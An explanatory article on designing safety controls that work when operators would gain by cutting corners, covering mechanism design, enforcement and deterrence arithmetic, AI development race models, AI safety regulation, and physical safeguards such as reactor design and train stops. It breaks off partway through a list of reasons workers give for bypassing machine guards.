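# Incentive-compatible safety controls that do not depend on actors behaving well

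## What does it mean for a safety control not to depend on good behaviour?

A safety control is a rule, device or arrangement that keeps a dangerous activity from doing harm. Examples include a limit on emissions, a guard on a factory press and a requirement to test an AI model before release. Some controls work only as long as the operator, the firm or person they govern, wants them to, while others work even when the operator would gain by taking less care. Economists call an arrangement incentive-compatible if each party serves its own interests best by following the rules, including any rule that requires it to report truthfully. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to build such arrangements. It developed around auctions, taxes and public goods, but the same reasoning applies to an oil refinery or a company that trains AI models.

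Under the US Clean Air Act, refineries must check their valves for escaping vapour, repair the ones that leak and report the results. During the 1990s, inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency repeated the measurements at 17 refineries. The refineries had reported an average of 1.3% of valves leaking, but the inspectors found 5.0%, according to an enforcement alert from EPA (1999). The reported and measured rates were close at one refinery (1.2% and 1.4%) but far apart at another (1.0% and 11.5%).

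This does not prove fraud, because a technician can miss leaks by accident. A regulator in the San Francisco Bay Area had found that holding the probe one centimetre from the valve, instead of against it, can miss 57% of the leaking valves. But refineries stood to gain from bad measurement. Most of the rules let a process unit drop from quarterly to annual checks if fewer than 2% of its valves leaked. A unit that found few leaks had fewer repairs to make and then less checking to do, so careful measurement meant more work for the refinery.

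US law gives companies a financial reason to report large oil spills. Under the Oil Pollution Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, the party responsible for a spill from an onshore facility pays for clean-up and damage up to a cap of $350 million, before adjustment for inflation. It loses the cap if it knows of the spill, or has reason to know, and fails to report it. Suppose a spill costs $600 million. A company that reports it pays $350 million, while a company that hides it pays $600 million if the authorities find out. Hiding the spill therefore costs more on average if the chance that someone finds and proves the violation is above about 58%, and a spill of that size is hard to hide.

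The arrangement has gaps. The cap is irrelevant to a $20 million spill, since the company owes the full amount either way. A company whose gross negligence or breach of a federal safety regulation caused the spill has no cap to lose, yet it has the most to conceal. In these cases, other penalties have to give companies a reason to report. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) points to US law on hazardous substances, under which failing to report a release can bring fines or prison on top of any penalty for the release. In general, the paper argues, violators will report if the penalty for reporting is no higher than the penalty for silence multiplied by the chance of detection. EPA follows similar reasoning in its Audit Policy. A firm that discloses its own violation and meets nine conditions escapes the entire penalty for the violation's severity,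 though the agency can still collect what the firm saved by not complying.

Both the leak rules and the spill law rely on reports from the operator. An honest report made the refinery worse off under the leak rules, but it makes the company better off under the spill law, at least for a large spill.

### Designing for knaves

The principle is much older than environmental law. David Hume wrote in *Of the Independency of Parliament* that political writers had established a maxim that in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who acts only from private interest. The designer should then use that interest to make him serve the public. Otherwise, on this view, citizens have no security, because they can rely only on the good will of their rulers.

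Hume thought the maxim that everyone should be assumed to be a knave was true in politics but false in fact. He found this odd and offered two explanations. Honour restrains people acting alone, but a member of a party can count on his own side to approve of whatever helps it, and he soon stops caring what opponents say. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if self-interest sways only the majority, the whole assembly acts as if it had no honest members. Both explanations apply fairly well to companies. Colleagues tend to approve of what helps the firm, and a decision binds the people who argued against it, so a company can need watching even if most of its employees are decent.

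James Madison applied the maxim to the design of government in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed US constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed authorship, but the internal evidence favours Madison.) Madison argued that officials in each branch should have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." They should also depend as little as possible on another branch for their appointment or pay. He thought that judges who relied on the legislature for their salaries would be independent in name only. He regarded dependence on the people as the primary control on government and called the rest "auxiliary precautions", so his line that no government would be necessary if men were angels is less gloomy about human nature than readers often take it to be.

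The knave, then, is a design assumption, like the flood that an engineer builds a dam to withstand but does not expect this year. Whether treating people as knaves turns some of them into knaves is a separate, empirical question.

### Hidden facts, hidden conduct and the option to leave

In *Mechanism Design*, Eric Maskin (2007) describes the field as the "engineering" side of economic theory. The designer starts with the outcome she wants and asks whether any institution would bring it about. This is hard because of private information, the facts that an operator knows and a regulator does not. For example, a regulator who knew which valves leaked could order the repairs.

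Maskin's example shows what can go wrong when a designer just asks people for the information it needs. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The best compromise is oil in one possible state of the world and gas in the other. Alice and Bob know which state they are in, but the authority does not, so it asks them and promises to toss a coin if their answers conflict. Alice prefers gas in both states and Bob prefers oil in both, so each always names the state that leads to their preferred fuel. Their answers always conflict, so the authority tosses a coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time.

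Maskin then changes the game so that Alice picks a row, Bob picks a column, and they get the fuel in the cell where the row and column meet.

| | Bob picks left | Bob picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks top | oil | coal |
| Alice picks bottom | nuclear | gas |

In the state where oil is the right choice, Bob ranks nuclear power first, then oil, coal and gas, so left is better for him whichever row Alice picks. Alice likes nuclear power least in that state, so she picks top and they get oil. In the other state, Alice ranks nuclear power first, then gas, coal and oil, so bottom is better for her whatever Bob does. Bob now ranks nuclear power last, so he picks right and they get gas. They get the right fuel both times, even though neither of them cares what the authority wants and the authority doesn't know the state in advance. Asking them directly was not incentive-compatible, because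 an honest answer could leave Alice or Bob without the fuel they preferred. The second game is incentive-compatible because each of them does best by making the choice that leads to the right fuel.

Moral hazard differs from private information in that it concerns conduct rather than facts. People take less care when others cannot see how careful they are, or when others will bear the loss. A driver with full insurance on a rental car may park it less carefully than his own. Roger Myerson (2007) gives a numerical example in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. A project needs 100 of capital and returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a diligent manager, it succeeds half the time. A manager who abuses the position lowers the chance of success to a quarter but gains private benefits worth 30. Investors can see whether the project succeeded but not how the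 manager behaved.

Diligence raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, so it is worth the manager's while only if success leaves him at least 120 better off than failure (25% of 120 is 30). Part of that 120 can be his own money, which he forfeits if the project fails, and the rest has to be a reward for success. A manager who stakes nothing needs the full 120 as a reward. He collects it half the time, so he costs the investors 60 on average, while the project's expected surplus is only 20. Myerson calculates that the investors profit only if the manager stakes more than 40 of his own money, or 40% of the capital.

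In the model, with a harsh enough punishment for failure, the investors would not have to pay the manager for success, even if the manager had no money at stake. But nobody would take the job, and Myerson compares the result to drafting an unwilling manager under threat of bodily harm. Such a punishment violates the participation constraint, the condition that an operator prefers staying under a scheme to leaving it. If a regulator imposed costs on each refinery that exceeded its profits, there would eventually be no leaks because the refineries would have closed.

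*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) combines deterrence and participation in a model of AI regulation. A company pays a fee to enter the market and can earn it back through a licence whose value depends on how its system performs in testing. Under the "obedience" condition, no non-compliant company can expect to recover the fee, so such companies stay out. Under the "feasibility" condition, every compliant company can expect to earn more than the fee, so these companies enter.

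They prove that for some requirements no set of licences meets both conditions. Suppose a system must score at least 60 on each of two tests. One of a company's models scores 90 and 50, and another scores 50 and 90, so each fails a test. If the company sends each query to one of the two at random, the service averages 70 on both tests and passes, though neither model has improved. If the regulator offers licences generous enough to make this mixed service profitable, the company can also profit from at least one of the failing models on its own. Tighter licences would prevent that, but would also turn away a service that meets the requirement as written. This problem typically arises with checklists on which a system must pass every item.

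The revelation principle lets a designer work out what any scheme could achieve by studying only those in which everyone reports honestly to a mediator and follows the mediator's recommendations. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which each person does the best they can given what the others do, which may include lying. For any equilibrium of any scheme, there is an honest-reporting scheme that produces the same results. The mediator collects the truth, works out the lies that everyone would have told in the original scheme, and acts as if they had told them, so nobody can gain by lying. Therefore, if no honest-reporting scheme can reach a goal, no scheme can. Honesty is an equilibrium of the new scheme, but there may be others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes auctions in which bidders tacitly share out the goods at a very low price,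 each bidding hard only to protect an expected share. Myerson also assumes that the mediator is trustworthy, and the proof doesn't show how to find such a mediator or make people keep to the permitted moves.

### Hurwicz's definition of enforcement

Leonid Hurwicz introduced the concept of incentive compatibility and shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Maskin and Myerson. Much of his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), is about enforcement, and in it he builds up his definition in steps.

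Hurwicz begins with the rules as written, which list the moves open to each player and the outcome of each combination of moves. The listed moves are the legal strategies. He then adds everything else a player could actually do. A refinery can measure every valve properly and report what it finds. It can also use illegal strategies, such as skipping the valves that are hard to reach or copying out last quarter's readings. Legal and illegal strategies together make up a player's feasible actions, which Hurwicz calls the true strategy domain.

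Hurwicz next asks what really happens after each move. A copied reading has consequences even though no rule-writer planned them. The report may be filed unread, or an inspector may turn up with a probe. Hurwicz insists that putting a law into effect takes money and information as well as legislation, so a fine has little effect if no agency can afford to pursue it. The feasible actions and their real consequences make up the "true game", which is the one operators play even if the regulator had a different game in mind.

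By this definition, enforcement succeeds when the outcomes of the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. A strong version requires that, for every player, each illegal strategy be worse than some legal one, whatever the other players do. Hurwicz says that a somewhat weaker standard seems more reasonable, without specifying it, because a person who normally obeys the law may lose by obeying when everyone else cheats. For example, an honest refinery pays for repairs that its competitors avoid by faking their readings. The natural candidate for the weaker standard is that obeying should be best as long as the others obey. A control that meets only this standard may have a second equilibrium in which everybody cheats, and the written rules alone will not determine which equilibrium an industry reaches.

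For the same reason, Hurwicz denies that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself. In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so some theorists conclude that it needs no policing. Hurwicz replies that they have compared only the legal moves. A chess player with no legal move that saves the game could still gain by illegally shifting a bishop while the opponent is out of the room. The self-enforcement argument also assumes a working system to process information, handle payments and deliver the outcome that the rules attach to each move, and someone has to run that system. Whether a rule can be made to work also depends on people's preferences, and Hurwicz cites Prohibition as a possible example of one that could not be made to work in the society that adopted it.

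### Three ways a control can hold

A control can hold because the bad act is impossible, because it is unprofitable, or because someone with other interests can stop it.

Hurwicz illustrates impossibility with a custom of leaving an offender on an island without a boat, too far out to swim ashore. The offender cannot escape, and nobody has to stand guard. In another of his physical examples, a car-park exit slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves the wrong way, but the driver can still use it. Many devices that are supposed to make an act impossible only make it more burdensome, and an operator with tools and time can often reduce the burden. Hurwicz thought physical means were perhaps the least important kind, though his examples come mostly from government, and a factory engineer might rank them higher.

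The spill cap, the manager's stake and the AI licences all work by making the bad act unprofitable. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions do not physically restrict anybody and assume a company that works out its expected gains and acts on them. An overconfident operator may miscalculate those gains, and one on the edge of bankruptcy may have nothing left to lose.

Madison's method relies on people with other interests to stop misconduct, and they need both a motive and the power to act. A neighbour who smells vapour from the refinery has only the motive. EPA's inspectors also had power, because refineries went back to quarterly checks when the inspectors measured more than 2% of valves leaking. People with other interests can also be inside the organisation. Hume asked why the House of Commons, which could withhold money from the crown, did not use that power to strip the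 crown of its own powers. He answered that most members had a private interest in not doing so, because the crown had so many offices to give out. Critics called that influence corruption, but Hume defended it as part of what kept the constitution in balance.

Hurwicz puts some hope in "intervenors", people who have the power to discourage misconduct and ethical standards that rule out corruption. He thinks they exist, perhaps in small numbers, and that well-run societies try to appoint them as judges. A control that needs an intervenor still depends on the intervenor's good behaviour. Hurwicz argues that self-interest can sometimes discourage misconduct without intervenors, though anyone who relies on inspectors must then ask what the inspectors gain by inspecting.

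### Four questions to put to any control

1. Who holds the facts? At the refineries the operator did, but EPA could go and measure for itself. Where nobody outside the firm can check, a rule that turns on the facts comes down to the operator's word.

2. Who can switch it off? A technician could disable more than half of a leak check by moving one hand a centimetre, possibly without knowing it. The person with that power may be several levels below the managers who agreed to the rule.

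3. What does violation gain, and what does it cost? The relevant cost is the one in the true game, after allowing for the chance of detection, and it can be far below the maximum penalty in the statute. The sum may also come out differently for the firm and for the employee who makes the decision.

4. What happens if the operator does nothing? A plant that ignores a duty to report goes on running until someone notices the silence. A plant that needs a permit before it opens has to come forward first, provided that someone is ready to keep it shut. Under the leak rules a unit stayed on quarterly checks unless it could show a low leak rate, so inaction left the stricter regime in place. The weakness was that the refinery itself produced the evidence for relaxing it.

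## When does cutting corners pay?

Gary Becker founded the economics of crime with *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats breaking the law as a choice like any other. In his theory, people offend when they expect to gain more than they would lose, on average, through punishment. This arguably describes companies better than individual criminals, since companies already employ people to weigh expected gains against expected losses.

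Suppose an operator can gain *b* by violating a safety rule. The gain might consist of money saved on testing plus extra sales from reaching the market sooner. Let *p* be the detection probability, the chance that the regulator finds and proves the violation, and let *F* be the penalty. Inspectors and courts make mistakes, so let *q* be the chance that an operator who complied has to pay *F* anyway. Violating the rule then brings in *b* − *pF* on average, while complying brings in −*qF*. Compliance pays when

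(*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *b*.

Deterrence depends on how much more likely inspectors are to punish the guilty than the innocent. If they punish both equally often, even an enormous fine gives nobody a reason to comply.

If a violation is worth $200 million to a firm, the penalty is $1 billion and the chance of wrongful punishment is 2%, the regulator must catch at least 22% of violations. This makes the chance of punishment 20 percentage points higher for a firm that violates the rules than for one that complies. If the penalty comes five years after the violation and the firm discounts future money at 20% a year, the $1 billion fine is worth about $402 million today ($1 billion divided by 1.2 five times), and the regulator must catch about 52% of violations. If the violation is worth $1.2 billion, no detection rate is high enough to deter it, because even certain punishment costs only $1 billion.

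The calculation assumes that the firm knows roughly how likely it is to get caught and cares only about the average outcome. An executive who expects to leave within three years also has little reason to worry about a fine that comes in five years. The regulator cannot always fix the problem by raising *F*, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

### Larger fines or better detection

Inspectors cost money, whereas raising a fine in a statute costs almost nothing, so it is tempting to inspect rarely and fine heavily. The table gives the smallest fine that deters the $200 million violation at various detection probabilities, with wrongful punishment still at 2%. The last column gives an honest firm's expected loss from wrongful fines.

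| Detection probability | Smallest fine that deters | Honest firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6.7 billion | $133 million |
| 10% | $2.5 billion | $50 million |
| 22% | $1 billion | $20 million |
| 52% | $400 million | $8 million |

Suppose the scheme is voluntary and offers a safety certificate that customers value. Membership is worth $50 million to an honest firm after compliance costs but before wrongful fines. If the detection probability is 22%, expected wrongful fines reduce that to $30 million, and the firm still joins. At 5%, the fine needed to deter cheating is so large that the honest firm expects to lose $83 million by joining, so it stays out and the scheme fails the participation constraint.

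In general, the fine has to be at least *b*/(*p* − *q*) to deter cheating. If membership is worth *w* to an honest firm, that firm will leave if the fine exceeds *w*/*q*. A fine can therefore deter cheating without driving out honest firms only if *p* is at least *q*(1 + *b*/*w*), which is 10% in this example. Halving the rate of wrongful punishment to 1% would lower this threshold to 5%, so more accurate inspections can help as much as more frequent ones.

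Better detection does not drive honest firms out if it adds no burden and *q* stays the same. But a regulator that doubles inspections without making them more accurate will raise *q* by accusing more innocent firms. A compulsory rule has a looser participation constraint, although firms can still move abroad or drop a product.

### How competition raises the gain

Three months of extra testing mostly just delays revenue for a firm with no rivals, but a firm with a close rival may lose the customers for good, which can make *b* far larger. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very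 hard to get.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

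Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival who takes the same precautions is worth *se*, so the cut gains the team ε*se*/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

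*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. When there are more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter, so each has less reason to take them.

The formulas in the paper also cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

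| What teams know | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

A large μ means that differences in skill matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety, which makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when μ is high and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on its margin over the second-place team, and extra teams tend to shrink that margin.

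Ignorance is the safest condition throughout, and Armstrong and colleagues call the danger added by knowledge "the curse of too much information". But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. When enmity and μ are both 0.5, two teams have a 67% chance of disaster if they know each other's capabilities and a 78% chance if each knows only its own.

The model has no regulator or fines. The winner of the race loses everything if its AI causes a disaster, yet teams still take risks because they may lose the race if they don't. So making a developer bear the full cost of its own accident may not stop it from cutting corners when it also fears losing to a rival. The model's numbers are weak evidence about real AI development, because nobody knows the value of μ there or whether safety slows a developer down at the rate the model assumes.

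### Rivals that can respond to each other

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the concern about the number of competitors. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether that makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

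The curse of information has held up less well. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, and harder when they discover they are close. It also points out that public knowledge can stop a state from wrongly believing it is behind and cutting corners as a result. Being behind need not lead to recklessness either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that lags behind a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

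The teams in the 2013 model also choose their precautions only once and cannot react to each other, so they can use information to judge how close the race is but not to keep an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continuously, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g* between those extremes. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

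If the disaster rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety research, the outcome depends on how that rate compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is how much faster each firm's profits grow when both go at full speed instead of keeping pace with safety research. The higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. It is higher because the rival's progress continues to hurt the firm. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace. Above 1, keeping pace is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

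Secrecy matters most when the disaster rate stays between the cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only on release, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices and keep it when the rival responds. In this middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. If the risk is below the lower cutoff, a shorter lag does not help because the firms would race anyway.

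This reverses the 2013 result for firms that can see and answer each other's moves, but more transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that cannot start again once they stop. They find that slow detection can leave both firms racing until disaster strikes. But when firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm risks less by waiting for the other to stop first. Still faster detection restores the incentive to stop.

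There is also some evidence from people playing race games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of one that Domingos and Han devised. In each round, two players choose between safe development, which advances them by 1 and has a cost, and unsafe development, which advances them by 1.5 but adds to the risk of a private setback. The game lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize, but a player who suffers the setback loses everything. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. That fits the idea that competition raises *b* and suggests that the firm in second place may need the closest watching. It is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a company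 with lawyers, a board and billions of dollars at stake.

### Measured and unmeasured safety

The discussion so far has treated safety as a single quantity, but a regulator usually sees only parts of it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why this matters in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies pay for employees with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A familiar example is a teacher who spends less time on curiosity and clear thinking because their pay depends on test scores, which do not capture either.

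A safety team willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary can spend those hours running a list of standard tests or looking for dangers that are not on the list. If the team finds the two jobs equally tiring and has no bonus for either, it has no reason to refuse whatever split its employer wants. If the employer then adds a small bonus for each completed test, the team gains by spending every hour on tests, and the search for new dangers stops. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus when both tasks matter and only one is measurable. Their result helps explain why many employment contracts have weaker financial incentives than simple economic models predict.

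Fines have the same problem, because no fine can deter carelessness that the regulator cannot observe. Raising the fine for failing the measured tests may make matters worse by drawing people away from the unmeasured work. The refinery leak rules had a similar flaw, since they rewarded low readings rather than careful measurement.

The conclusion depends on the tasks competing for the same time and attention. Sometimes they support each other. A company that has to keep detailed records of its training runs may find it easier to investigate strange behaviour, so rewarding good records also encourages investigation. The unmeasured task may also have its own reward, such as professional pride, so stronger incentives for other tasks draw away only some of the effort.

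### When profit alone pays for safety

If accidents cost a company customers or money, a safer product gives it an advantage over its rivals, so competition does not always make carelessness more profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a large language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies with AI chatbots, and a chatbot might damage its agency's reputation by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

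The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting training data. It then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms add their own safety training, then decide how much to produce. Accidents become rarer as safety data accumulates, but each additional batch helps less than the last. The provider's data benefits every firm, but it is less suited to each firm's work than the firm's own data.

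Each firm has a target level of safety, at which another unit of data costs as much as it saves. The target rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the cost of data. If the provider contributes more to safety, the firms contribute less by the same amount, and total safety stays at the target until the provider's contribution alone exceeds it.

Competing firms choose a higher target than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of a firm's benefit from lower accident costs comes from taking sales from its rivals, which does not benefit the industry as a whole. For example, if five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs halve when the data doubles, the firms' target in the model is about 53% above the level that would maximise joint profit. But adding more firms lowers each firm's target, because each sells less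 and so saves less by avoiding accidents. With enough firms, the provider has so many customers for its safety work that total investment rises again.

The provider may invest too little for a different reason. It bears none of the accident costs directly. It profits from safety only by charging more for access, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with its customers. In the model, suppose the provider gets half the gain through a subscription fee and its data transfers to the firms' tasks at a rate of 0.5. If the firms are still adding their own training, the provider collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they have no way to do so because each negotiates separately.

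Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the access fee in this model, because the provider passes the cost on. Subsidies for safety data and larger penalties for accidents do raise safety. Tsoy also finds that a minimum standard, for the provider or the firms, never lowers total investment. But a standard that is too strict may violate the participation constraint, causing firms to stop using the model or the provider to leave the market.

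These results cover ordinary errors, such as toxic language and bad advice, and explicitly exclude catastrophic risks. This matters because a profit-seeking firm invests in safety here only to the extent that it loses from accidents itself. The results on regulation also assume perfect enforcement, with audits and fines strong enough that nobody gains by breaking the rule, so (*p* − *q*)*F* already exceeds *b*. They describe the effects of a standard that everybody obeys and don't address whether anybody would obey it.

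### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) conclude in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that weak minimum standards can backfire. In their model, a generalist builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. The generalist invests in safety and performance first, and the specialist sees the result before adding to it. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety and performance of the final product.

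In the paper's simplest example, the two companies share revenue equally, and safety and performance do not affect each other's cost. Each unit of safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue, so it is worth 0.5 to each company. Adding *x* units of safety costs a company *x*². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units, because beyond that point more safety would cost it over 0.5 per unit. The final product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

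Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.4. The unregulated product already meets this standard, but the rule lets the generalist stop investing in safety, knowing that the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.4 alone. The generalist's revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The same happens for any standard between 0.375 and 0.5.

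A standard for both companies can have the opposite effect. The table shows each company's payoff from safety, leaving out performance, which does not change.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Final product at least 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Generalist at least 0.5, final product at least 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

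With the stricter pair of standards, safety doubles and both companies earn more. They could not have reached this result by promising each other to invest more, because each would gain by breaking the promise. Regulation works as a commitment device because each company can invest knowing that the other must do so too.

Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic, as in this example, and each company would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, then some weak standard for the specialist backfires. In simulations, the effect remained when the companies could negotiate their revenue shares. A standard for the generalist alone never backfires in the model.

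Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of direct competition and bargaining. The two models differ in how downstream companies respond to the provider's level of safety. Tsoy's firms have a target level of safety, so they make up the difference if the provider does less, and a standard below the target changes nothing. In the earlier model, the specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever it receives, unless a standard forces it to add more, so the generalist's contribution affects the final level of safety until the standard allows the generalist to withdraw it. Which model is more accurate depends on what companies actually do when they receive a less safe AI system. A weak rule is probably harmless if they test the product against a fixed internal standard, but it could do damage if they have a fixed safety budget.

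Whether the standard backfires also depends on enforcement, because the model assumes that the specialist cannot break it. If the specialist can, then once the generalist has withdrawn, meeting the 0.4 standard gives the specialist a payoff of 0.04, while ignoring it and adding the usual 0.25 gives 0.0625. The specialist will cheat unless the expected penalty is at least 0.0225. A generalist that foresees the cheating has no reason to withdraw, because it would earn only 0.125 from such an unsafe product, so safety stays at 0.5 and the rule has no effect. But if the generalist wrongly expects the specialist to comply, it withdraws and safety falls to 0.25, half the level without the rule.

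## Can a device take the choice away from the operator?

Fines and inspections are meant to make breaking a rule worse for an operator than following it, but the operator can still break it. A device can sometimes make breaking the rule impossible, just as deep water stops Hurwicz's offender from leaving an island.

Machine designers consider three kinds of protection in a fixed order called the hierarchy of controls. They first try to remove the hazard, for example by making the gap in a press too narrow for a finger. If they can't, they add a guard, such as a cover or a light barrier that stops the press when a hand breaks the beam. They use instructions and warning signs for whatever danger remains. The narrow gap protects a worker whatever he does, while a guard protects him until someone disables it, and a sign works only if he reads and obeys it on every shift. *Risikobeurteilung von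 Maschinen und Anlagen* (2019), a guide for machine makers from Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), argues that a machine may need no guard if its designers have already reduced the risk, which leaves almost nothing to tamper with.

The TRIGA research reactor, which General Atomics developed in the 1950s, comes close to eliminating the danger of a runaway power surge. Freeman Dyson, who worked on the design, recalled that Edward Teller wanted a reactor that high-school children could play with safely. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and if this speeds up too much the core can overheat before anyone responds. TRIGA fuel contains hydrogen, which slows the neutrons and makes them better at splitting uranium. As the fuel heats up, the hydrogen slows them less effectively, so a surge dies away within a fraction of a second. Staff don't have to notice it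 or decide to shut the reactor down. A reckless operator would have to replace the fuel to remove this protection. Large power stations also need a way to carry heat away after the reaction stops, because their fuel keeps producing a lot of it.

A train stop acts automatically but leaves the hazard in place. In the version long used on the London Underground, a metal arm beside the track rises when a signal turns red. If a train passes the signal, the arm strikes a valve under the train, which applies the emergency brakes. The train stops even if the driver doesn't see the signal or chooses to ignore it, but someone still has to maintain the arm and the valve.

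Protection of this kind can also be switched off. In September 1997 an express train passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express had two protective systems. One sounded a warning at signals and braked if the driver did not respond, but it was out of action after a fault. The other could have stopped the train automatically, but nobody had switched it on. The train could still enter service with both systems off.

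### Why workers disable guards

Accident statistics rarely record whether someone had disabled a guard, and people who do it have reasons to keep quiet. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied the problem for the German accident insurers, using two questionnaires. They gave the shorter one to 940 people connected with metalworking firms. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were trainees on safety courses who worked in or managed the firms. The longer one covered 202 cases of defeated safeguards, meaning safeguards that someone had disabled or worked around so that they no longer protected. Inspectors filled it in when they found such a case on a routine visit or an employee pointed one out.

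The study is best known for the figure of 37%, which is a share of protective devices, though some later accounts describe it as a share of machines. The questionnaire, which DGUV publishes with the report, asked what percentage of the protective devices on machines was permanently defeated and what percentage temporarily. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, give the average answers as 14% and 23%, which add up to 37%.

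The difference can be large because a machine often has several devices. If every machine had three, and each device had an independent 37% chance of being defeated, about 75% of machines would have at least one defeated device. If the same machines tended to have all three defeated, the share would be much closer to 37%.

The 37% is also an average of opinions. The researchers had considered a full count, but the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms. The firms' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate than the whole group, but still nearly a third.

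The 202 cases cannot show how common defeating is, because every one of them involved a defeated safeguard. They also probably include too many obvious cases and too few hidden in software. They are more useful for explaining why people do it. DGUV's full report gives the workers' answers when inspectors asked what they gained:

- About a quarter mentioned faster work and higher output.
- Many wanted a better view of the tool or the workpiece.
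- Just over 9% said they could not do the job otherwise.
- About 8% could clear faults more efficiently, and about 7% could set up the machine faster.

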